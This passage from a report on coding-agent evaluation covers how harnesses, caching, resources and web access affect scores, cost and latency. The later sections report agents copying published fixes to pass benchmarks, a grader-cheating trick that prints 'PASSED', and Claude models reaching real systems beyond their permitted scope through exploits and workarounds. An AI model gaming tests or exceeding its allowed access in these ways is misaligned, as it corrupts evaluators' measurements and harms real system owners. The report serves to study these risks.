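Settings also affect when compaction starts. Claude Code compacted at about 78,000 tokens with the setting Liu and Han chose for the Qwen models, and at about 168,000 with its default setting for GLM-5.3-Flash. If a test and the product use different settings, the model's context will contain a different history late in a long task.

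### Benchmark adapters

The largest effect comes from how an agent's solution reaches the grader, which has little to do with how the agent works. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant harness, to 350 bug-fixing tasks in two ways. The minimal adapter started OpenClaw in the task's container, sent it the task and relied on the model to write its solution as a patch. A patch lists the changed lines with their line numbers and surrounding text, and a small formatting error can make it unusable. The grader could not apply 69.1% of these patches.

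With the full adapter, the model edits the files, and the benchmark's own program then exports the changes from Git, the version-control system. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply. The pass rate with GLM 5.1 rose from 19.3% to 71.2%, averaged over three runs. (The slightly different figures that Liu and Han quote apparently come from another version of the paper.)

The agent's ability to fix bugs accounts for little of that difference. With the minimal adapter, about 108 patches could be applied, and about 68 of them (63%) solved the task. With the full adapter, about 72% of the patches that could be applied solved it. So the low score mostly reflects how badly the model writes patches by hand, which a developer using an agent would not ask it to do.

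Harnesses still perform differently when they all have complete adapters. Zheng and colleagues gave seven harnesses complete adapters and ran each three times, and the best and worst were 10 to 24 points apart, depending on the model. Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent last with all three models. Most of the seven harnesses are general assistants, which may differ more on coding tasks than the coding products that Liu and Han compared.

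### Removing tools

Claude Opus 5's results changed little when Liu and Han removed tools from Claude Code. With all its tools, it solved 36, 35 and 35 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs. It solved 36 and 37 when it had to edit files through the command line, and 34 when it had editing tools but no command line and so could not run tests.

Other models reacted very differently. Fan and colleagues compared their full set of tools with a version that offered only the shell. These are the pass rates, in percent:

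| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

Each figure comes from a single run. The smallest Nemotron's losses on both benchmarks are statistically significant, as are the changes for Mistral and the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified. The shell-only version also lacked some of the harness's safeguards, such as an automatic check for errors after each edit, so the two versions differ in more than the number of tools.

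The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that had been removed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after such a call, and the average attempt fell from 71 turns to 15. Mistral often stopped too soon on SWE-bench Verified, where 32.8% of its shell-only attempts ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. On Terminal-Bench, Mistral had used the shell for 72% of its actions when other tools were available, which probably explains why removing them did no harm there.

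A tool can also be present but broken. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, and the download fails without network access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance for their main results but also tested OpenCode without it. In that test, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks. On the larger set, it scored only about 2 points lower, and Qwen3.8-27B scored about 2 points higher. A broken search tool evidently does not consistently lower scores, at least when the agent can search through the shell.

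### Prompts and planning

A harness may choose its prompt based on the model's name, as OpenCode does. All the models in Liu and Han's study received OpenCode's default prompt. If a company tested an unreleased model under a code name, the model could receive a different prompt than it would after release.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of a common addition that instructs the model to write a plan and keep it up to date, and repeats the current plan to it at each turn. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the smallest Nemotron's pass rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. The share of its attempts that ended before it edited a file fell from 69% to 28%. The three larger models scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower with planning, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

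*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) also found that planning helped a small model. In Claude Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only part of these gains came from the prompt. The planner could also explore the codebase for up to 500 turns before the usual 100 turns of work began, and Sonnet may have diagnosed the bug for the smaller model.

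### Thinking settings

In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower without its reasoning, or "thinking", than with it, based on two runs of each. Without thinking, results were worse on 10 of the 45 hard tasks and better on 2 (p = 0.04), but this difference would not remain significant after correcting for testing three harnesses.

Turning off thinking did not lower the score in Claude Code or OpenCode, where extra steps may have compensated for the missing reasoning. The median attempt grew from about 104 to 126 steps in Claude Code and from 56 to 79 in OpenCode, but shrank from about 107 to 98 in mini-SWE-agent, where the score fell. Some models may still score lower without thinking in Claude Code. HY4-Preview solved 23 hard tasks there with thinking and 18 without, although a difference of that size between two single runs could be chance (p = 0.27).

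A company can also change this setting unintentionally by testing with an old release. A year-old release of Claude Code left extended thinking off by default, so a test that still used it would measure a model without extended thinking. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of the hard tasks in that release, so it lost little or nothing. A setting may also have no effect on some servers. Claude Code requested a particular reasoning effort for the Qwen models, but the software serving them ignored the request.

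### Models trained in one harness

Developers of open models often fine-tune them on trajectories from a single harness, most commonly OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues compared four fine-tuned models with their two base models. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified, in percent.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
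| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Liu and Han cite a loss of up to 29 points, the Nebius model's drop from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, but two drops in the table are larger. Nex-N1 loses 35 points in mini-SWE-agent, even though its training data came in several formats. SWE-Lego loses 44 points in OpenCode, which in most attempts could not parse any of the model's tool calls.

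Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these gaps to fine-tuning, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. But the base models also had fewer points to lose. Qwen3-32B scores only 28% as high in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenHands, a larger proportional drop than for any of the three models fine-tuned from it. The other model family fits the explanation better, because the base model retains 56% of its OpenHands score and the fine-tuned Nebius model retains 41%. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are also previously published figures, so differences in test conditions may explain some of the gaps.

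Their own training experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts in Claude Code, which raised its pass rate by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. An evaluation in OpenCode would have missed most of the improvement that Claude Code users would get. The commercial models in the whole-harness comparisons had at most a small advantage in their own developers' harnesses, so this problem may mainly affect smaller models with narrow training.

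### Changes between releases

An offline test may also use an older release of the harness than developers do. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code harness, which came out over a few months. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Average pass rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward or downward trend.

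Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that chance cannot explain the fluctuations, because the two runs agreed on 87.7% of outcomes. That agreement still leaves a flip rate of 12.3%. If all the releases were equally good, the average of two runs would have a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{50 \times 0.123}}{2 \times 50} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. The best and worst of 35 equally good releases would then typically be about 10 points apart. The observed range of 16 points suggests some real differences between releases, but smaller ones than the range implies. For the same reason, single upgrades are hard to interpret. Version 0.3.0 scored 7 points higher than version 0.2.3, but among 34 successive upgrades, chance alone would produce one or two changes that large.

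The evidence that the agent's behavior changed is clearer. It produced a patch for 52% to 94% of tasks, depending on the release. Drops in quality most often accompanied changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model, although this is only a correlation.

The study also left out one release because a bug had severely restricted its tools. That was reasonable for studying long-term trends, but developers who installed that release would have had the bug too. The results therefore describe drift among working releases and understate how bad a single update can be.

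A model can also keep its performance when the harness it was trained in is updated. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model in one version of Claude Code, where it solved 52.8% of tasks, and it solved 54.6% in a later version with different tool definitions.

### Traces that agents leave behind

An agent's work can interfere with the grader after the attempt ends. The original SWE-bench Pro ran its tests in the same container that the agent had used. When Dan and colleagues revised the benchmark, they found several faults that this caused. In 44 runs, agents had edited stored reference outputs that belonged to the hidden tests, and the grader could no longer install its own versions. Some agents had used Git to set their changes aside and restore them later. This could leave outdated compiled files, so Python ran the old code during grading instead of the fix.

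Grading in the agent's container also lets the agent cheat. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could pass without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Their revised benchmark applies the agent's patch to a fresh container and runs the tests there. This prevents such tampering but also discards any useful changes outside the patch, such as a newly installed package, which a developer would normally keep.

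### When can a capable model compensate?

A model can work around a mismatch only if the harness gives it another chance to act. Claude Opus 5 could edit files through the shell when its editing tools were missing. But a model could not recover after OpenCode had ended the attempt, or after a grader had rejected its patch for a formatting error. The largest losses mostly come from failures like these, where the attempt ends early or the software cannot read the model's output.

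Some models also give up when they could have continued, and a high score in a familiar harness does not rule this out. Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified than the largest Nemotron when both had all the tools, but with only the shell, Mistral lost 23 points and Nemotron gained almost 4. The evidence that frontier models adapt better is limited. Liu and Han removed tools from only one such model, on 45 tasks, which is too few to exclude a moderate loss.

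## How do harness differences change cost and latency?

Two harnesses with the same model can solve about the same number of tasks, even when one costs several times as much as the other. The harness resends the conversation at every step (one model call and any tool calls it makes), so most of the input in a long attempt is text the model has already processed.

### Why a lighter harness can use more tokens

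Liu and Han trace the cost differences to the preamble, the text that each step adds to the history, and the number of steps. If every step adds the same amount, the total input is approximately

$$T = P\,n + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

where $T$ is the total number of input tokens in an attempt, $P$ is the number of tokens in the preamble, $n$ is the number of steps, and $g$ is the number of tokens that each step adds to the history. The harness sends the preamble $n$ times. It resends the text from the first step $n-1$ times, the text from the second step $n-2$ times, and so on, which adds up to $n(n-1)/2$.

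On the 45 hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code had a preamble of 16,600 tokens and took 104 steps on average. mini-SWE-agent had a preamble of only 800 tokens but took 141 steps. The formula gives

$$T_{\text{Claude Code}} = 16{,}600 \times 104 + 5{,}356\,g, \qquad T_{\text{mini}} = 800 \times 141 + 9{,}870\,g$$

If $g$ is the same in both harnesses, their total inputs are equal at about 357 tokens per step. Above that, mini-SWE-agent uses more total input, even though its preamble is a twentieth the size of the other harness's.

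The equal $g$ is an assumption. The measured history typically grew by 1,308 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,037 in mini-SWE-agent. With those values, the formula gives about 8.7 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.3 million for mini-SWE-agent, so mini-SWE-agent's slower growth does not make up for its 37 extra steps.

The formula doesn't hold after compaction, because the history suddenly shrinks. Using an average number of steps makes the result too low, since the total grows with the square of $n$ and a few very long attempts can account for much of it. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the formula gives 23 to 41% less input than Liu and Han measured. It is more useful for explaining why harnesses differ than for predicting how much a run will cost.

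### Cost differences between harnesses

Liu and Han calculated costs from each attempt's tokens and the vendor's prices. Where the table gives two ratios, they come from separate runs.

| Model and task set | Most expensive harness | Cheapest harness | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode | 3.2 and 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, hard tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | 1.7 and 2.0 |
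| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard tasks | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard tasks | OpenCode | Claude Code | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard tasks | Claude Code | The other two, tied | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | 1.03 |

OpenCode was the cheapest harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but the most expensive with the model that replaced it, so a company that changes models cannot assume its harness will stay cheap.

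With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 steps and mini-SWE-agent took 80. Most of the difference in their total input came from the input per step, which was about 75,000 tokens for Claude Code and 46,000 for mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode took 55 steps and sent only 35,000 tokens per step. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but the extra spending produced no detectable gain in pass rate.

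Costs also change between releases of the same harness. Liu and Han note that token use nearly doubled over the 35 releases of Qwen Code that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested. In Liu and Han's own test with Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code cost $0.73 per attempt, while the newer one cost $1.51 to $1.83, mainly because the old release left extended thinking off. An evaluation that uses an old release can therefore estimate the pass rate almost correctly but underestimate the cost by more than half.

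If a test limits token use, differences in how many tokens harnesses use can cause differences in pass rate. Liu and Han rescored the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run in which the three harnesses had almost equal pass rates, counting every attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's pass rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%.

### The price of cached input

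With *prefix caching*, the server stores its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, so providers charge less for those tokens. The discount varies widely. DeepSeek charges 3.3% of the full input price for cached tokens, and Zhipu AI charges 28.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic charges 5% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the October 2026 prices in *Taurus* (2026), a paper on labelling CT scans with Claude Code.

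Applying DeepSeek's prices to the GLM tokens, and Zhipu's to the DeepSeek tokens, changed the size of the gaps but not how the harnesses ranked by cost. With the GLM tokens, Claude Code cost 1.86 times as much as mini-SWE-agent at Zhipu's prices and 2.09 times as much at DeepSeek's.

Because cached input is discounted, a large gap in tokens may mean a much smaller gap in cost. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares its own harness, SPELL, with Codex on 80 Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-5.4. Codex used 7.3 times as many tokens per task, but its reported cost was only 1.8 times as high ($46.96, against $25.72 for SPELL). Over 90% of Codex's tokens were cached input, while SPELL wrote more than three times as much output, the most expensive kind of token. At the listed base prices, Codex's tokens would have cost about $27. A surcharge on very long prompts may explain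 why the reported cost was higher.

### The 65-fold and 40-fold gaps

The largest published gaps are in tokens rather than money. Vats and Golev quote two Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for Claude Opus 4.5, which used 256.9 million input tokens in the lower-scoring harness and 3.9 million in the other, a 65-fold difference. In their own experiment, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million versus 28,000 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 1.55 million versus 37,000 with MiniMax M2.5).

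The 40-fold gap probably reflects how the harnesses count tokens as well as how many they use. Goose's total for Qwen is roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is less than the preamble of mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness in Liu and Han's study, even though Goose also sends a list of the project's files, so Goose's count probably leaves out much of the input it sent repeatedly. Vats and Golev say token counting may be a cause, but they also suggest that a 40-fold difference in tokens means roughly 40 times the spending, which their data cannot support.

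Omitting cached tokens from one harness's count could create most of such a gap. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. All but 2.34 billion of the 54.90 billion input tokens were read from the cache, so a count without cached tokens would be about 23 times too low. The opposite error occurred in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), where Claude Code reported no cache reads when connected to the researchers' own model server, so all its input counted as fresh.

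Dan and colleagues found smaller gaps between harnesses. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses. These gaps are closer in size to Liu and Han's cost ratios and, like those ratios, depend on the model.

### When the cache fails

A cache failure can raise costs without affecting the agent's answers. In July 2026, a faulty update to LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from harnesses to model providers, moved system messages to a different part of the prompt, so the start of the prompt no longer matched the cached version. LiteLLM (2026) reported that the cache hit rate for affected Claude Code users fell from about 90% to 25–45%, and their daily spending doubled or tripled. The completions were still correct, so a test that measured only the pass rate would have missed the fault.

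Pauses also cause cache misses, because providers delete stored results after a period without use. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 97.5% of input tokens came from the cache when a step followed a tool result, but only 84.4% when it followed a message from the developer. Low hit rates began to appear after pauses of more than five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed the cache. Switching models during a conversation also causes misses because each model has its own cache, so the next turn is slower and more expensive, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

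An offline test usually sends the next request as soon as the last tool finishes, so it has few cache misses caused by pauses. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, studied 35,037 sessions of a deployed coding agent whose cache entries expired after five minutes. They estimate that reprocessing expired text accounted for 31.5% of the total cost. Zhu and colleagues estimate that avoiding misses after developers' pauses would have saved at most 12.8% in their data. The two groups measured slightly different things, but both found a substantial cost that a test without pauses would largely omit.

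### Where the time goes

Token counts are a poor guide to latency because much of the response time is spent running tools. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, tools took about 60% of the response time and the model about 40%. The median request took 38 seconds and the average 4.3 minutes. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of tool time. Dan and colleagues likewise found that GLM-5.3 spent 30 to 58% of its time testing, building and checking code, depending on the harness.

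Model speed depends partly on conversation length. Codex produced about 43 tokens per second with 12,000 to 23,000 tokens of input, but about 29 with 185,000. A benchmark task usually starts a new conversation, whereas a developer may make several requests in the same one.

Compaction can also cause a long wait, because the model has to write a summary before work continues. In the sessions Chang and colleagues studied, compaction took 156 seconds on average, and 1% of compactions took at least 775 seconds.

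The harness also affects whether the server can use its cache. Liu and Han ran the Qwen models on their own machines with vLLM, a program for serving models. Claude Code's caching pattern made each step about twice as slow, so they gave it twice as much time as the other harnesses. They do not explain the cause, but the vLLM documentation describes a possible one. Claude Code began adding a different code to the system prompt for every request, so vLLM could not reuse the cached prompt. vLLM has handled this automatically in versions after 0.17.1, and Liu and Han used 0.27.1, so they may have encountered a different problem. Their timings are weak evidence of how fast Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers.

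### Why test latency may not match production

A replica with the same model, harness and settings can reproduce production accuracy while handling only a few requests at a time. Time spent in a queue makes a developer wait longer, but it doesn't change the prompt, so it should barely affect the pass rate unless a time limit ends the attempt.

Chang and colleagues measured how much other users' work can slow a request. A server usually processes several requests together in a *batch*. A request with 10,000 tokens of context took 8.0 milliseconds per output token when it ran alone. Adding one request with 128,000 tokens of context to the batch raised this to 11.1 milliseconds, and adding two raised it to 14.4. Sharing the machines that run the tools can also slow a task. Eight copies of a Codex task took 54 seconds on average when each had its own processors, and 66 seconds when they shared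 the same total number of processors.

Rare delays matter more for agents than for single answers because an agent makes many model calls. If one step in a hundred is unusually slow, and slow steps occur independently, about 65% of 104-step attempts will contain at least one. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median model response took 4.9 seconds, but one in a hundred took at least 1.3 minutes. A short test on a quiet server may contain few such delays, and they would not be visible in its average response time.

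A replica often underestimates latency, but it can also overestimate it. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) reports a load test in which a code-generation model's median latency nearly doubled as requests increased. The production system adds capacity automatically, so it may not slow down as much under the same load. An unrealistic cache can also make a test slower than production. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) warns that if the shared start of the prompts is subtly broken, a test still produces latency figures, but they are for an empty cache.

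No published study appears to have measured the same coding agent's latency both in an offline test and in production. Chang and colleagues come closest, with controlled experiments and a day of production records, but they state that the production study "complements rather than directly validates" the experiments. They found that load, pauses and long conversations can change latency considerably, but they give no factor for converting a replica's latency into the latency developers experience.

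## How do machines, network access and time limits change the score?

An agent's commands need memory, processor time and often a network connection. A sound approach can fail if the test supplies less of these than production does, and the agent may pass a task it could not solve in production if the test supplies more.

### How a brief memory spike ends an attempt

Anthropic found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) explains the cause and measures its effect.

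Container software reserves memory for each task in advance, called the *guaranteed allocation*, and shuts the container down if its memory use reaches a separate setting, the *kill limit*. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory for each task, and Anthropic's system used that amount for both settings. If the amount is 4 gigabytes, an agent that normally uses 3 but momentarily needs slightly more than 4, perhaps while compiling a program, loses its container and fails the task. The company that runs containers for the official leaderboard lets them briefly exceed their allocation.

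Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. These are the results for three of the six:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
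| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly made the test more stable. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the pass rate did not clearly rise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the pass rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt that no longer hit an error had passed, about 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the gain to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites, which means that removing the limit made the test easier.

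One Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing several large Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit can therefore affect which model scores higher. Extra resources always helped Anthropic's own models, but by different amounts. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

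The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. On 227 problems with ten attempts each, giving the agent five times as much memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 points.

### Choosing the limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a kill limit for every task. The kill limit should be far enough above the guaranteed allocation to absorb brief spikes, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount meets this condition. Other benchmarks may need a different multiple, and evaluators should report it with their scores.

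This is good advice for comparing models, but a company that wants to predict production results should also consider the machines its agent will run on. An agent on a developer's own computer usually has no kill limit of its own, while a cloud agent gets a machine of a fixed size. If the product's cloud machines are small, a test without resource limits will overestimate the pass rate.

Anthropic also advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. In its experiment, moderate differences in resources accounted for just under 2 points, on top of sampling error. A rerun of Terminal-Bench 2.0 can easily change the score by 3 points, so that threshold is too low for a single run.

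### Counting attempts that crash

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt that ends because of a fault. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it counted provider errors, such as rate-limit errors, as failures. For its public results, it normally resolves such errors before reporting a score. Liu and Han excluded attempts lost to infrastructure faults but counted those that reached a time or step limit.

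Excluding crashed attempts assumes that they would have passed as often as the others, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they would not. If an agent passes 60% of all attempts and 5.8% crash, excluding the crashes raises its pass rate to 63.7%. That 3.7-point increase is larger than the roughly 2 points Anthropic gained by preventing almost two-thirds of its crashes.

Infrastructure problems can prevent some tasks from running. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for this reason. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

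### Agents that look up the published fix

The maintainers' fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks are usually still on GitHub, so an agent with web access can look them up.

Before they cut off the network, Liu and Han audited 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that 312 of them (71%) had fetched the published fix. In 152 cases, the agent's request included the number of the task's bug report or of the change that fixed the bug. Attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. If the lookup caused that whole difference, it raised the overall pass rate by about 18 points, but this estimate is rough because agents may have searched more often on some kinds of task than on others. Liu and Han discarded these pass rates and restricted access at the network instead of in the prompt.

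Cursor found the same behavior in a frontier model. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 attempts on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting. A second agent read each trajectory without knowing whether the attempt had passed, and judged that the model had retrieved the known answer in 63% of the successful attempts.

In 57% of attempts, the model found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the Git history supplied with the task, which still contained the later fix. One agent found a web page that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution.

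An agent can also discover that an old task has already been solved. One agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, using the copy of jq installed in the container. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that the bug had been fixed and began looking for the fix.

Cursor reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness, which hid the Git history and blocked all internet access except to package registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These are some of the pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual, in percent:

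| Model and reasoning setting | Standard harness | Stricter harness | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.55 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.80 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |

The restrictions changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 was almost 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but more than 4 points behind it in the stricter one. The restrictions also reduced the apparent progress between versions of Opus, cutting version 4.8's lead over version 4.6 from 14.8 points with open access to 6.0 without it.

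A model that retrieves a fix may not have needed it. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks, and 63% of those passes, or about 55% of all tasks, used a retrieved fix. Its score fell by only 14.1 points under the restrictions, so it could evidently solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks in that 55% unaided.

Cursor has an interest in criticising public benchmarks, but it had little commercial reason to publish that its own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study.

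Liu and Han found much less of this behavior in Claude models, which fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, but the two studies used different benchmarks, models and prompts. Jain notes that attempts to find the answer became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. Liu and Han's prompt restriction may have had the opposite effect on Claude. A model that rarely looks up answers in one harness may therefore do so more often in another.

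### Closing off the answer without closing off the web

Evaluators can block the sites most likely to contain the answer. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version of the benchmark that hides the original Git history and blocks five GitHub addresses. Agents can still reach copies of the fix on other sites, and the Center warns that its changes may not be comprehensive. Epoch AI observes that a blocklist also needs constant maintenance because new copies of benchmark material keep appearing.

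Allowing only approved sites is more secure, but it removes more of what a developer's agent would normally have. In production, the agent can usually read current documentation, install packages and search for other people's reports of the same error. Liu and Han preserved part of this by providing a package mirror, a local copy of packages agents might install, but they still had to drop eight tasks because their grading tests call a public web service.

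Cursor's stricter harness removed documentation and published fixes together, so it is hard to tell how much the missing documentation alone lowers scores. Some of the drop for Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 may come from losing this legitimate help. Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on both benchmarks, so it apparently had little need for online documentation on these tasks. It may need documentation more when a developer's project uses a library released after the model was trained, because it could not rely on memory.

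Tasks from private codebases largely avoid the conflict because their fixes are not on the public web, so the agent can search freely without finding the answer. Jain gives this as one reason for preferring CursorBench.

### Internet access and safety

Live internet access also lets an agent affect real people's systems, and keeping the tasks private does not prevent this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside company's test environment had left it open.

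The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used to deliberately give models internet access in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one such test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables access by default. In all these tests, the evaluators had turned off safeguards that ordinary users' models have, so this rate is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would do the same in production.

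On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also bypassed a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

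Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It had deliberately given some tests access so that it could grade Claude on real-world tasks (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic did not publish the share of runs in which Claude misbehaved, so outsiders can't judge how much risk the suspension removes.

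The suspension protects the owners of real websites but makes the tests less realistic. An offline evaluation cannot measure how well an agent uses the live web, or whether it would submit a form it shouldn't. A local copy of a documentation site can replace some of what is missing, but services that require a login, change their data or limit the rate of requests are much harder to imitate.

Evaluators can also leave network access on and monitor it. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm would end a legitimate attempt, so evaluators using such a monitor need to count those interruptions separately from the agent's failures.

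Removing access can also cause problems if nobody checks that the tasks can still be completed. Anthropic warns that when an agent can't complete a task, or the system it is supposed to reach is offline, it often looks for another route, which may be out of scope. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable and to state boundaries in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may be false.

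### Time limits and slow servers

When attempts have a time limit, slow service can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise finish. Suppose an attempt may last 15 minutes, and each step takes 5 seconds for the model and 5 for the tools. The agent can take 90 steps. If the server slows down and the model needs 7.5 seconds per step, the agent can take only 72. A task that needs all 90 steps would then fail, although a developer could get the same result by waiting a few more minutes.

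Liu and Han checked whether a shorter time limit explained OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B. On the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode had 96 minutes per attempt and Claude Code had up to ten hours. In the first run, nine of OpenCode's attempts reached the limit, and six of those failed. The other three passed because the agent had already fixed the bug when time ran out.

When Liu and Han gave OpenCode ten hours as well, no attempt ran out of time, compared with 12 over the two original runs. It passed 32 of 89 attempts, up from 31. Most of the attempts that had run out of time were apparently not close to a solution, much like the crashed attempts in Anthropic's memory experiment. But 96 minutes is a generous limit, and a much shorter one could interrupt more attempts that would have succeeded.

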